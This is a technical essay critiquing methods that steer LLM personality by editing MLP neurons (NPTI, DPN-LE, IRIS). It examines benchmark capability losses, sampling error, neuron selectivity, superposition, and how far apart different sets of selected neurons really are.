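For a model that scores 75% on the 1,319 questions of GSM8K, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,319) = 0.012, or 1.2 points, so a 95% interval extends about 2.3 points either way.

The loss of ability is the difference between two such scores. Both runs use the same questions, so only questions whose result changes contribute to the error in that difference. If an edit changes the result on a tenth of the questions, the interval for the difference is about 1.7 points either way, compared with about 3.3 if the runs were independent. Neither group reports how many results changed, so the correct interval for each edit is uncertain.

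Deng and colleagues report ten changes in GSM8K score. Six of them, including the small gain under high conscientiousness, are no larger than 2.3 points and are hard to distinguish from noise. Of the other four, only the changes for low extraversion and low openness exceed 3.3 points. The smallest loss that Zheng and colleagues report on this benchmark is 5.16 points, and all ten of their changes are larger than sampling error could reasonably explain.

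Two tests of the same unedited model give a practical indication of how much scores vary without an edit. Wei and colleagues, who also followed the settings in Meta's Llama documentation, got 78.8 on GSM8K and 75.1 on CommonsenseQA, which differ from Deng and colleagues' baselines by 0.9 and 1.4 points. Eight of the ten CommonsenseQA changes in the first table are no larger than that 1.4-point gap. The 7.0-point loss under high neuroticism is clearly larger. It also exceeds the margin of error, which would be about 3.7 points even if the test had only 1,000 questions and the runs were independent.

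Deng and colleagues measure all ten GSM8K changes against the same baseline run. If that run scored a point too high by luck, every edit would appear to lower the score by an extra point, so the fact that nine of the ten changes are losses is weaker evidence than it may seem.

The same calculation applies to the two question-answering tests, for which Zheng and colleagues used 1,000 questions each. If the runs are treated as independent, the margin of error for a difference in exact-match scores is about 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 4.1 on TriviaQA. Four edits change the HotpotQA score by more than the margin, but two raise it and two lower it, so there is no clear overall effect. All ten edits lower the TriviaQA score, seven of them by more than the margin. NPTI did reduce factual recall in this experiment, though much less than it reduced math performance.

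### The same pattern on a different scale

The two experiments largely agree on which edits do the most harm, although the sizes of their GSM8K losses differ by a factor of about 16 on average. For the low direction, the traits fall in the same order in both experiments, from largest loss to smallest: openness, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism. Two unrelated orderings of five traits would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching. For the high direction, neuroticism is the most damaging and conscientiousness the least in both experiments. The average loss in the low direction is about 2.5 times the average in the high direction in both.

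Across all ten edits, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.93. It is probably this high partly by chance, since there are only ten pairs and the smaller set is so noisy. Still, it would be hard to explain if Deng and colleagues' changes were only noise. A baseline score that was high by chance couldn't explain it either, because that would add the same amount to every loss and leave the correlation unchanged.

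Zheng and colleagues probably edited much the same neurons as the original experiment. They would have been unlikely to reproduce the order if they had edited the wrong ones, and their neuron counts per set are close to the original figure. The disagreement therefore probably arose because something about the second experiment either made the edit stronger or made its effects count for more in the measurement.

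The unedited model scores 77.9 in one experiment and 75.36 in the other, a difference of only about 2.5 points. So whatever differs between the two set-ups must lower the edited model's score a lot while barely affecting the unedited model's, unless Zheng and colleagues ran the two models under different conditions. In that case, the difference between their scores for the two models would not measure a loss of ability.

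### What could explain the gap

The papers leave out most of the details that would settle the matter. Both link to a code repository, but these are the conditions as the papers describe them:

| Condition on GSM8K | Original experiment | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | follows the Llama documentation | not stated |
| Exact prompt | not printed | not printed |
| How the program finds the final answer | not stated | not stated |
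| Limit on answer length | not stated | not stated |
| Whether the edit acts while the model reads the question | not stated | not stated |
| Edit strength γ | 1.4 in the text, apparently lower for openness | 1.4 |
| Trait and fluency scores for the edit | measured | copied from the original paper |

Worked examples are solved problems placed before the test question to show the model how to reason in steps and present the answer. Deng and colleagues mention a "0-shot" setting, meaning no examples, only for IFEval, which implies that their GSM8K prompts contained some. An edited model may continue in the style of such examples if it sees them, but answer as the character it has been pushed toward if it doesn't. This explanation would fit the baselines well, because an instruction-trained model can usually solve such problems without examples.

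A persona prompt could have a similar effect. Even when Deng and colleagues describe no trait, their PersonalityBench prompt tells the model not to overthink the answer and to express its genuine feelings, instructions poorly suited to a math test. If Zheng and colleagues left such text around the GSM8K questions, it could have made the edit lower the score more. There is no direct evidence that they did, and this explanation also requires that the text barely changed the unedited model's score.

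Answer extraction is another possible cause. A GSM8K scoring program picks one number out of a long reply, often by looking for a fixed phrase or taking the last number. An edited model might calculate correctly but leave out the phrase, or finish with a remark that contains another number, and the program would then mark the solution wrong. TriviaQA scores would be affected less if the program searched for the reference answer anywhere in the reply. Such a search could also produce the odd exact-match scores.

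A limit on length would also affect math more than trivia, since the final number usually comes at the end. But Zheng and colleagues found that the talkative high-extraversion model lost 14.56 points, while the reserved low-extraversion model lost 60.27. If long-winded replies were the main problem, the talkative model should have lost more. Replies that are too short, or that skip the working, fit this result better.

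The edit itself may also have been stronger than the original. The original openness edit probably used a γ well below 1.4, which would explain some of the 66-point loss for low openness. This would explain less of the 60-point loss for low extraversion, because Deng and colleagues' plots for that trait include 1.4. The size of each addition also depends on a₉₅, and neither paper specifies which text to use to collect the activations behind it. The same γ could produce a larger edit with different text.

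The effect of clipping also depends on whether Zheng and colleagues applied NPTI to the gate or, as DPN-LE does, to the full product. Clipping the gate nearly silences a neuron, but the full product can be strongly negative, so clipping it would remove the positive values and leave all the negative ones. The paper describes the edit only as a change to activation values in the MLP layers, which could mean either.

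In their comparison of methods, Zheng and colleagues copied NPTI's trait and fluency totals from the original paper instead of measuring them again, which would have helped to rule out an overly strong edit. It is therefore unknown whether the model that scored 9% on GSM8K also had the copied openness total of 8.50 and fluency total of 9.83. If it did, the two groups' results probably disagree because they tested math differently. If its fluency had collapsed, the edit was stronger than the original one, and the copied scores belong to a different model from the one tested on math. This also affects their case for DPN-LE, which relies on NPTI's losses for comparison.

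On the published evidence, the missing worked examples and a stronger edit are the most plausible explanations, and both could have contributed. A fairly simple experiment could separate them by testing the same edited model on GSM8K with and without worked examples and measuring its fluency. Someone could also read a hundred of the answers marked wrong to see whether the model made mistakes in the math, refused to solve the problem, or reached a correct answer that the scoring program failed to detect.

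Until someone does this, neither set of losses can be treated as typical of NPTI. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that the edit can leave math ability almost intact under favorable conditions. The later results suggest that this may no longer hold when the prompt or the implementation changes, which would matter to anyone using the method outside a benchmark.

### A related method under similar conditions

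IRIS, which Wei and colleagues built on NPTI, is a useful comparison. It sorts the PersonalityBench search questions into 30 everyday topics, such as technology or family, and looks for neurons separately within each topic, using the same threshold of 10 percentage points. For a new question, IRIS compares the model's activations with the stored pattern for each topic and gives more weight to the neurons from similar topics. It then multiplies the amount given by NPTI's formula by these weights and adds the result to the neurons' activations.

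The group tested IRIS on the same LLaMA model. The table shows the change in points from the unedited score, again with the high direction first.

| Trait | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited score | 78.8 | 75.1 |
| Openness | −1.0 / −9.5 | −1.4 / −0.1 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.9 / −8.4 | +0.2 / −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −5.3 / −3.4 | −1.5 / −1.4 |
| Agreeableness | −6.4 / +1.0 | −1.3 / −1.8 |
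| Neuroticism | −2.1 / +0.9 | +1.0 / −0.6 |
| Average | −3.1 / −3.9 | −0.6 / −0.9 |

Wei and colleagues call the decline marginal for most edits. That is fair for CommonsenseQA, but four of the GSM8K losses are between 5.3 and 9.5 points, well beyond sampling error. Even the worst IRIS result is far from the collapse that Zheng and colleagues found with NPTI. IRIS also has a slightly stronger personality effect, with an average trait total of 9.59 compared with NPTI's 9.43. Editing neurons selected by NPTI's rule therefore doesn't have to ruin a model's math, at least with the test settings in Llama's documentation.

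This is not a replication of NPTI, because the two edits differ in more than the choice of neurons. IRIS clips opposing neurons only if their topic has a weight above 0.10. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns the 30 topics' similarity scores into shares of 1. By the published formula, if the other 29 topics were equally similar to the question, a topic would need a similarity score about 1.2 higher than theirs to pass 0.10. Scores range only from −1 to 1, so this should rarely happen. If the code follows the formula, IRIS may do almost no clipping, which would make it gentler than NPTI in one respect.

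IRIS also produces a different pattern of losses. Low openness is the most damaging edit in all three experiments, but low agreeableness, which lowers the score under NPTI by 3.2 points in one experiment and 33.21 in the other, slightly raises it under IRIS. Across the ten edits, the correlation between the losses under IRIS and those reported by Deng and colleagues is only about 0.37. Different methods of editing toward the same traits therefore don't always produce the close match seen between the two NPTI experiments, which strengthens the case that the losses in those two experiments share a cause in NPTI itself.

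Wei and colleagues say these tests evaluate "general instruction-following capabilities", although GSM8K mainly tests math and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge. They have no capability scores for NPTI and did not use IFEval, so the only direct measurements of instruction following are NPTI's IFEval scores, which fell by up to 5.4 points under high extraversion.

Wei and colleagues' case studies suggest that IFEval would be worth running on IRIS. When asked to write a fairy tale, the NPTI model pushed toward low openness complains but then writes an imaginative story, while the IRIS model resists the task. Wei and colleagues consider the IRIS response the better portrayal of a conventional person, and they acknowledge a trade-off between expressing a personality and completing a task. An instruction-following test such as IFEval would count the refusal as a failure.

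### What fluency scores miss

The fluency score can't replace a test of ability. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge fluency from a prompt that contains the answer but not the question, so the score can't show whether the answer is correct or even relevant. The PersonalityBench questions have no correct answers anyway.

The published results show that an edited model can stay fluent while losing ability. NPTI's fluency total for neuroticism is 9.91 out of 10. Each direction contributes at most 5, so the high-neuroticism answers average at least 4.91, yet the same kind of edit lowers the CommonsenseQA score by 7.0 points. IRIS's fluency total for openness is 9.78, so the low-openness answers average at least 4.78, yet that edit lowers the GSM8K score by 9.5 points.

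Deng and colleagues used fluency to limit the edit strength. Their rule guards against garbled text, but it would accept a model that gives wrong answers fluently, such as explaining that three boxes of 12 eggs contain 38 eggs.

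## What it means for a neuron to be specific to personality

Zheng and colleagues variously call the neurons that DPN-LE selects "personality-related", "personality-specific", and "trait-exclusive". These labels mean different things, and there can be good evidence for one but none for another.

A neuron is sensitive to a trait if its activity differs between the trait's high and low directions. It is selective if it responds to the trait and little else, and causally specific if changing it changes the trait without affecting the rest of the model's behavior. A personality-related neuron only has to be sensitive, while a personality-specific neuron must have all three properties.

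### A neuron for emotional wording

Imagine a neuron that responds to emotional wording, such as "terrified", "thrilled" or a row of exclamation marks. An experimenter records how often it is active in several kinds of text, with these invented results:

| Text | Share of tokens at which the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Answers in the role of an anxious person | 45% |
| Answers in the role of a calm person | 20% |
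| Song lyrics | 50% |
| Angry product reviews | 47% |
| Instructions for a tax form | 8% |

The neuron's δ for neuroticism is 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25, so NPTI would select it. It is sensitive to the trait but not selective, because it is just as active in lyrics and reviews. An experimenter with only the two sets of persona answers can't tell it apart from a neuron that is active almost only in anxious answers.

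Raising this neuron's value would probably make the model sound more anxious, so the edit would seem to work. But it might also put emotional language into a summary of the tax form. The neuron would then affect the neuroticism score without being causally specific to neuroticism.

Changing a selective neuron may also have no visible effect, because other neurons do the same job. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Llama-3.1-8B, where six neurons favor words that start with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one of the six made almost no difference, while removing all of them changed most predictions. A group of neurons can therefore be causally specific even if testing its members one at a time shows no effect.

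It is also unclear what should count as "little else". Worry, self-doubt and emotional wording are part of how an anxious person writes, but they also occur in text unrelated to anyone's personality. If a model represents neuroticism as a combination of such components, it may have no neuron for the trait itself, even if every neuron has one clear function. Editing these components could still change the trait, but it would also affect any other text that uses them.

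### Comparing many conditions at once

NPTI compares two conditions, which is enough to find sensitive neurons but not to show that they are selective. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a study of multilingual models, goes further by looking for neurons in LLaMA-2 and other models that are specific to one language. Its first author, Tianyi Tang, also co-wrote NPTI. Both methods start by counting how often a neuron's gate value is above zero.

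The group ran Wikipedia text in several languages through each model, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron, this gives an activation probability pₖ for every language k. Dividing each probability by their sum gives shares qₖ that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares:

entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + …)

Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of a neuron's total activation probability and highest when all languages have equal shares. Tang and colleagues select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also require a neuron's activation probability in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

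The table applies the rule to four invented neurons and four languages.

| Neuron | Chinese | Japanese | French | Spanish | Chinese − French | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.19 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.72 |

For neuron A, the probabilities add up to 0.75, so the shares are 0.80 for Chinese and 0.067 for each of the other three languages. The entropy is then 0.18 + 3 × 0.18 = 0.72. The highest possible value for four languages is ln 4, or 1.39.

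Neurons A, B and C have the same difference of 0.55 between Chinese and French, although C is active in every language except French. Their entropies differ, so entropy can distinguish them. Neuron D has the same entropy as A, but the threshold removes it because it is active on at most 6% of tokens in any language.

Low entropy alone doesn't prove that a neuron belongs to one language. The rule selects 1% of neurons in any model, even one in which no neuron is very selective. It also accepts neurons that several languages share, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes. In the largest LLaMA-2, the rule selects about 23,000 neurons, but the counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron counts as specific to 1.5 languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*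 (2025) adds that the results depend heavily on the thresholds.

Tang and colleagues therefore tested causal specificity separately, in the experiment that inspired NPTI's clipping. When they set one language's neurons to zero in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, performance fell mainly in that language. This result depended on how they selected the neurons. When they calculated entropy from average activation values instead of activation probabilities, zeroing one language's neurons interfered with other languages. Selecting neurons that were active on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear pattern.

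They also had GPT-4 grade the largest model's answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the normal score in each language and the change in points after they switched off random neurons, the Chinese neurons or the Spanish neurons.

| Language of the answers | Normal score | Random off | Chinese off | Spanish off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | −0.12 | −1.84 | −0.79 |
| French | 4.19 | +0.03 | −0.63 | −1.62 |
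| Spanish | 3.51 | −0.16 | −0.55 | −1.50 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.56 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | +0.26 | −0.60 | −0.82 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.30 |

Switching off the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score by 1.84 points and the other scores by an average of 0.48. The Spanish neurons are much less specific. Switching them off lowers the Spanish score by 1.50 points and the French score by 1.62. Someone who tested only Spanish could easily have concluded from the large drop that these neurons affect only Spanish.

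### Even a many-way comparison can pick up wording

The entropy rule compares more conditions than NPTI does, but it can still find neurons that respond to something other than what the experimenter intended. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used the rule to find a language's neurons twice, once from text in its normal script and once from the same sentences in Latin letters. If the neurons responded to the language itself, the two sets should be similar. For Hindi they were almost completely different. Across languages with other scripts, the overlap (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.3.

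Scrambling word order had much less effect, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Most of these results come from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, but Verma and colleagues report the same separation by script in LLaMA-3-8B. Many supposed Hindi neurons appear to be specific to the Devanagari script, or to the tokens it produces.

Extraverted and introverted answers differ in wording as well as in what the person decides to do, so a neuron that distinguishes them may be responding only to the wording. One way to test this is to rewrite the extraverted answers in a flat, formal style without changing the person's decisions, then compare them with introverted answers in the same style. A neuron for extraversion should still distinguish the two sets, while a neuron for cheerful wording should not.

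An experimenter could apply the entropy rule to personality by treating the ten trait directions as ten languages. This would remove neurons that respond to many kinds of persona. However, the neuron for emotional wording might still pass, because high neuroticism could be the only one of the ten personas that uses much of it. Selectivity always depends on the alternatives tested, so to rule this neuron out, the comparison would also have to include text without a persona, such as lyrics, reviews and arithmetic.

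### Why one neuron may have several functions

Many neurons can be expected to fail a test of selectivity because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a topic or a grammatical form. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) recounts that researchers have long known about polysemantic neurons.

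One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In one experiment, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

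The geometry shows what this costs. Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. Suppose only one feature is present, with a strength of 1. Reading the other four by projecting onto their directions gives

cos 72° = 0.31 (twice) and cos 144° = −0.81 (twice).

None of these four features is present, so all four readings should be zero. The network sets negative values to zero, which removes the two readings of −0.81, but the two of 0.31 remain as interference unless it also subtracts a small amount from every reading. This works best when a feature appears alone. If each feature is present 10% of the time, the other four are all absent in 0.9⁴ = 66% of cases. If each is present half the time, that falls to 6%. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare, and most of the things a language model has to recognize are unlikely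 to appear in any given sentence.

Now suppose the two stored numbers were the values of two neurons. With one corner of the pentagon on the first axis, the five features would have these coordinates:

(1, 0), (0.31, 0.95), (−0.81, 0.59), (−0.81, −0.59), (0.31, −0.95)

The first neuron takes part in all five features and the second in four. Raising the second neuron's value to strengthen one of its four features would also disturb the other three.

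A layer with thousands of neurons has room for much more of this. It can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has neurons, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that if a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, its neurons must on average respond to more than one feature each. It also gives an example from real language models, where several neurons respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to other inputs, but the phrase is the only one they have in common, so their combined activity identifies it.

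Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, because a network with fewer features than neurons could still spread each feature over many neurons. In either case, a trait might correspond to a fairly clean direction in the layer even though no single neuron is specific to it.

### How far this holds in real language models

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their result would carry over to real networks. Later evidence suggests that superposition is common in language models, although much of it concerns the residual stream or the model's vocabulary, not MLP neurons. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found strong superposition in how four families of open models fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. *Representational Capacity* (2026) points to Claude 3 Sonnet, from which researchers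 extracted millions of interpretable features, far more than the model has dimensions. This is evidence of superposition only if the model uses the extracted features.

Two recent studies of MLP neurons give more support to the idea of specific neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B match a verb to its subject, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behavior. This was as compact as a description using features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into cleaner parts. Researchers had often used such tools because they assumed individual neurons were too tangled to be useful.

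Shilov and colleagues searched the same model more broadly, looking for groups of up to 128 neurons that repeatedly matter together across 10 million pieces of text. They then tested on new text whether each group was necessary, meaning that removing it changes the model's prediction, and whether it was sufficient, meaning that the prediction stays the same when they remove nearly all the other neurons in the same layers.

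A slightly larger group of neurons that included the six for "an" passed both tests on 20,339 pieces of text, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This is unusually good evidence of specificity because the researchers had not chosen the text to contain the word.

Groups of this kind explained the contribution of at least one layer for only 10.3% of the texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues caution that their search may have missed others, and that a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The groups mostly handle narrow tasks such as completing common phrases, suppressing a particular word, formatting and grammar, and none of the categories the researchers named concerns personality or style. This is weak evidence against personality neurons, because the tests cover only the next token and a trait appears over a whole answer. Still, a grammatical rule that comes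 up constantly and has one right answer is a more natural candidate for a few dedicated neurons than a trait such as openness.

A network's architecture also affects how many functions its neurons have. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLP blocks allow only a few neurons to be active at once, and most of its neurons have one clear meaning. LLaMA-3-8B has no such constraint, so many of its neurons probably have several functions. We can't identify those neurons from superposition alone, so we have to test the ones that a personality method selects.

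### The argument for trait-exclusive neurons

Zheng and colleagues try to show from activation patterns that personality-specific neurons exist and that NPTI edits many others. Their argument has three premises:

1. From layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct onward, activations for the two directions of a trait form separate clusters.
2. Some neurons respond strongly to only one direction.
3. The neurons in the area where the directions overlap serve both personality and general knowledge.

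They conclude that an editor should select neurons with a large effect in one direction, because these are "truly personality-specific".

Zheng and colleagues identified separate clusters using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They gave the model 1,000 questions with high-trait descriptions and 1,000 with low-trait descriptions. For each prompt, the values of all 14,336 neurons in a layer form one point. PCA projects these points onto two dimensions, where the high-trait and low-trait prompts form visibly separate clusters from layer 12 onward.

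The separation looks real, since the same pattern appears for all five traits and, from layer 14 onward, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But it doesn't show that any particular neuron distinguishes the two directions well. Suppose 1,000 neurons vary independently and the two groups of prompts differ on each neuron by only a tenth of a standard deviation. Together, these differences separate the groups by 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2 standard deviations, enough for two distinct clusters. The plots would look much the same whether a few specialized neurons or a large part of the layer caused the separation.

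The earlier layers may still distinguish high prompts from low ones, even if the plots don't show it. A two-dimensional plot shows only the directions with the most variation, and in an early layer the questions' topics may vary more than the personas do. The difference between high and low prompts could then lie in a direction that the plot leaves out.

### What the model has just read

Zheng and colleagues record the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. Every prompt ends with the label "###Response:", so the last token is always the same. The groups differ in the earlier text, mainly in the personality description.

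The attention blocks carry information about the description in the prompt forward to the last token. A neuron's activation there may differ between the groups because the model is about to answer as an extravert, or because the prompt contains the word "outgoing". It makes sense to record at this position, since the model predicts the first word of its answer from it, but the recording can't distinguish between these explanations.

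NPTI may therefore select neurons that track the wording of the answers, and DPN-LE may select neurons that track the wording of the descriptions. DPN-LE has only 80 descriptions for each direction, so each appears in 12 or 13 of the 1,000 prompts on average, and the data contain much less variety than a reader might expect from 1,000 prompts.

A simple control would keep the descriptions but change the task. The model could read about an outgoing person and then translate the description into French instead of adopting the persona. Neurons whose activity differed just as much in this task would probably be responding to the description. Another control would replace the personality descriptions with opposites that have little to do with personality, such as living in a hot or a cold country. If the clusters separated just as clearly, the plots would show how the model handles any pair of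 opposite descriptions.

### Prompts are not neurons

The plots don't support the claim that some neurons respond to only one direction, because each point is a prompt, not a neuron. Where red and blue points overlap, high-trait and low-trait prompts produced similar activations. This overlap can't show that certain neurons belong to both directions or to neither.

To choose neurons, Zheng and colleagues use a separate measure called Cohen's d:

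d = (mean under high prompts − mean under low prompts) / σ

σ = √((σ²ₕᵢ₉ₕ + σ²ₗₒ𝓌) / 2)

Here σ is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the neuron's values in the two groups. If a neuron averages 0.50 under high prompts and 0.30 under low ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each group, its d is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.20 = 1. DPN-LE puts neurons with d above 0.8 in a high set and those with d below −0.8 in a low set. It also requires the raw difference between the two means to be large.

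Zheng and colleagues describe these sets as "mutually exclusive", but the definition guarantees this whatever the descriptions are about. A neuron has one value of d for a trait, and that value can't be both above 0.8 and below −0.8.

A positive d doesn't mean that the neuron responds only to the high direction either. The neuron in the example is active in both groups. It might also average 0.50 without any personality description, in which case the low prompts suppress it and the high prompts have no effect. Checking this requires neutral prompts, which the selection doesn't use.

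DPN-LE measures the full product inside the MLP block, which can be well below zero. A neuron that averages −0.10 under high prompts and −0.50 under low ones has a positive d, so it can enter the high set if its values don't vary too much. But its average contribution to the residual stream is five times as large in magnitude under the low prompts.

### How common a large effect is

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, but the two groups still overlap a great deal, so a neuron with this d is far from responding to one direction alone. If the values follow normal distributions, a randomly chosen high prompt gives a higher value than a randomly chosen low prompt only 71% of the time.

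Large effects are also very common in this data. For each model, Zheng and colleagues took the first layer in which they saw the clusters separate and counted the neurons with a d above 0.8 or below -0.8.

| Trait | Neurons in LLaMA's layer 12 | Neurons in Qwen's layer 14 | Share of LLaMA's layer | Share of Qwen's layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 5,799 | 9,491 | 40.5% | 50.1% |
| Conscientiousness | 3,499 | 6,403 | 24.4% | 33.8% |
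| Extraversion | 4,124 | 7,969 | 28.8% | 42.1% |
| Agreeableness | 3,067 | 6,894 | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| Neuroticism | 4,186 | 6,892 | 29.2% | 36.4% |
| Average | 4,135 | 7,530 | 28.9% | 39.8% |

Raising the threshold doesn't change the picture much. For openness in LLaMA, 59.9% of the layer's neurons exceed 0.5, and 30.4% still exceed 1.0.

Chance can't explain these numbers, so these neurons are sensitive to the difference between the prompts. With 1,000 prompts in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.04 when the true effect is zero. Even if only the 80 descriptions per direction counted as independent, the standard error would be about 0.16, and a d of 0.8 would still be five standard errors from zero.

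But large effects are too common to identify personality-specific neurons. The five trait counts for LLaMA add up to 20,675, but the layer has only 14,336 neurons, so some neurons must show a large effect (above 0.8) for more than one trait. At least 1,585 neurons must do so, since each can be counted at most five times. If the effects for different traits were statistically independent, about 45% of the layer would exceed 0.8 for two or more traits. In Qwen, the average neuron exceeds 0.8 for almost two traits.

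One likely reason for so many large effects is that a description shifts the whole residual stream, which is the input to every neuron in the next MLP block. This shift will raise some neurons' values and lower others', whatever their usual functions are. The prompts also all end with the same token, so the neurons' values may vary little within each group, which would make σ small and d large.

In practice, the effect-size test excludes few neurons. In the two cases that Zheng and colleagues present as the noisiest, it removes only 1% to 4% of the neurons with the largest raw differences. For Qwen, they lower the threshold to 0.3 because they consider its differences generally weaker than LLaMA's. Yet in the layers they counted, a larger share of Qwen's neurons than of LLaMA's exceeds 0.8, and 67% of Qwen's exceed 0.5 for openness. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore exclude few of them.

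### The missing general-knowledge data

The PCA analysis doesn't support the premise that the remaining neurons serve general knowledge, because all of its prompts come from PersonalityBench. None is a request for a historical fact or a calculation, so the data can't show which neurons the model uses for either.

A neuron's sensitivity to a persona also doesn't show whether it is useful for general knowledge. A neuron with a d of 2 may help with arithmetic, and so may one with a d near zero, though it may also do very little. Selecting neurons with large effects therefore can't exclude those that also serve other purposes, although Zheng and colleagues write that their selection excludes neurons "involved in general language processing".

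To test this, an experimenter could record the same neurons while the model solves math problems and answers trivia questions, then check whether the neurons selected for personality are less active on these tasks than other neurons in the same layers. Zheng and colleagues suggest a similar step for future work when discussing their method's limitations. They would identify neurons that correlate strongly with reasoning tasks and exclude them, which implies that DPN-LE may currently select some of them.

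## Tests across traits, situations and tasks

Some researchers have looked beyond the two ends of a single trait. They compared neurons across the five traits, across everyday topics for one trait, and across tasks such as judging sentiment or summarizing news. Most report how much two sets of neurons overlap.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

An overlap of 25% is hard to interpret without knowing how much two random sets of neurons would share. One common measure, the shared fraction, is the proportion of one set's neurons that also belong to the other. Another, the Jaccard overlap, is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Verma and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap to compare neurons for different scripts.

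Suppose two sets each contain a proportion p of a model's neurons, picked at random. A proportion p² then falls in both sets, and 2p − p² falls in at least one. Chance therefore gives

shared fraction = p² / p = p

Jaccard overlap = p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Size of each set | Shared fraction by chance | Jaccard overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 30% | 17.6% |
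| 40% | 40% | 25% |

The chance-corrected overlap is the observed overlap divided by the chance value. A value of 1 means the sets share as many neurons as expected by chance, and a value below 1 means they share fewer.

The correction must also account for layers. If two sets each contain 10% of a model's neurons, drawn at random from the same half of its layers, each set fills 20% of that half, and the two share 20% of their neurons on average. That is twice the overlap expected if they were drawn from the whole model, and it comes only from their shared location.

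### Neurons that single out one trait

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct that respond to one Big Five trait and not the other four. They used the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 60 short statements, 12 for each trait. Their prompt tells the model that it is a classifier and asks it to name the trait a statement belongs to, rather than play a character.

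They scored each neuron by its average precision. To score a neuron for extraversion, they sorted the 60 statements by the neuron's value at the last token of the prompt, from highest to lowest. At each extraversion statement in the list, they calculated the share of statements so far that concerned extraversion. The mean of these shares is the neuron's average precision for extraversion.

In a small example with six statements, suppose the three about extraversion come first, third and sixth. The average precision is

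(1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72

A neuron that ranks every extraversion statement above all the others scores 1. With 12 extraversion statements among 60, a random ranking scores about 0.25 on average.

This tests selectivity only among the five traits. All 60 statements are about personality, so a neuron that is more active for extraversion than for the other traits could be just as active for a report about a football crowd.

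Harada and Hamada took the top 10% of neurons for each trait, about 46,000 per set, and found that the chance-corrected Jaccard overlap was far below 1 for every pair of traits. They read this as evidence that the sets are largely separate. They concede that their method selects neurons that distinguish one trait from all the others, and would miss neurons that serve two traits.

The scoring method itself reduces the overlap between the traits' neuron sets. Extraversion and openness statements can't both fill the first 12 places in a neuron's list, so a neuron with a high score for one trait tends to have low scores for the others, even if its values are random. If the score were simply the mean value for one trait minus the mean over all 60 statements, random values would give any two traits' scores a correlation of −0.25, and the top 10% sets would have a chance-corrected overlap of only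 about 0.4. A fairer baseline would shuffle the trait labels among the statements and repeat the selection. Without that baseline, an overlap below 1 is weak evidence that the traits have separate neurons.

Twelve statements per trait is also very little data for ranking 458,752 neurons. If the statements were ordered at random for every neuron, about 470 neurons would still have extraversion statements in all of the first four places. Some of the selected neurons were therefore probably selected by chance. Chance can't explain all of them, because the 1,000 best neurons for each trait concentrate in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, and chance selections would spread evenly over the layers. Selecting neurons on half of the statements and scoring them on the other half would show how many are reliable.

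### Changing what a probe reads and what the model writes

Harada and Hamada also tested whether these neurons have a causal effect. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trait from the residual stream at a given layer. Then they changed neurons in layer 16, where the probe was most accurate. They set the top 30% of neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their values on that trait's statements. They set the top 30% for the statement's true trait to the 1st percentile of their values on statements about other traits.

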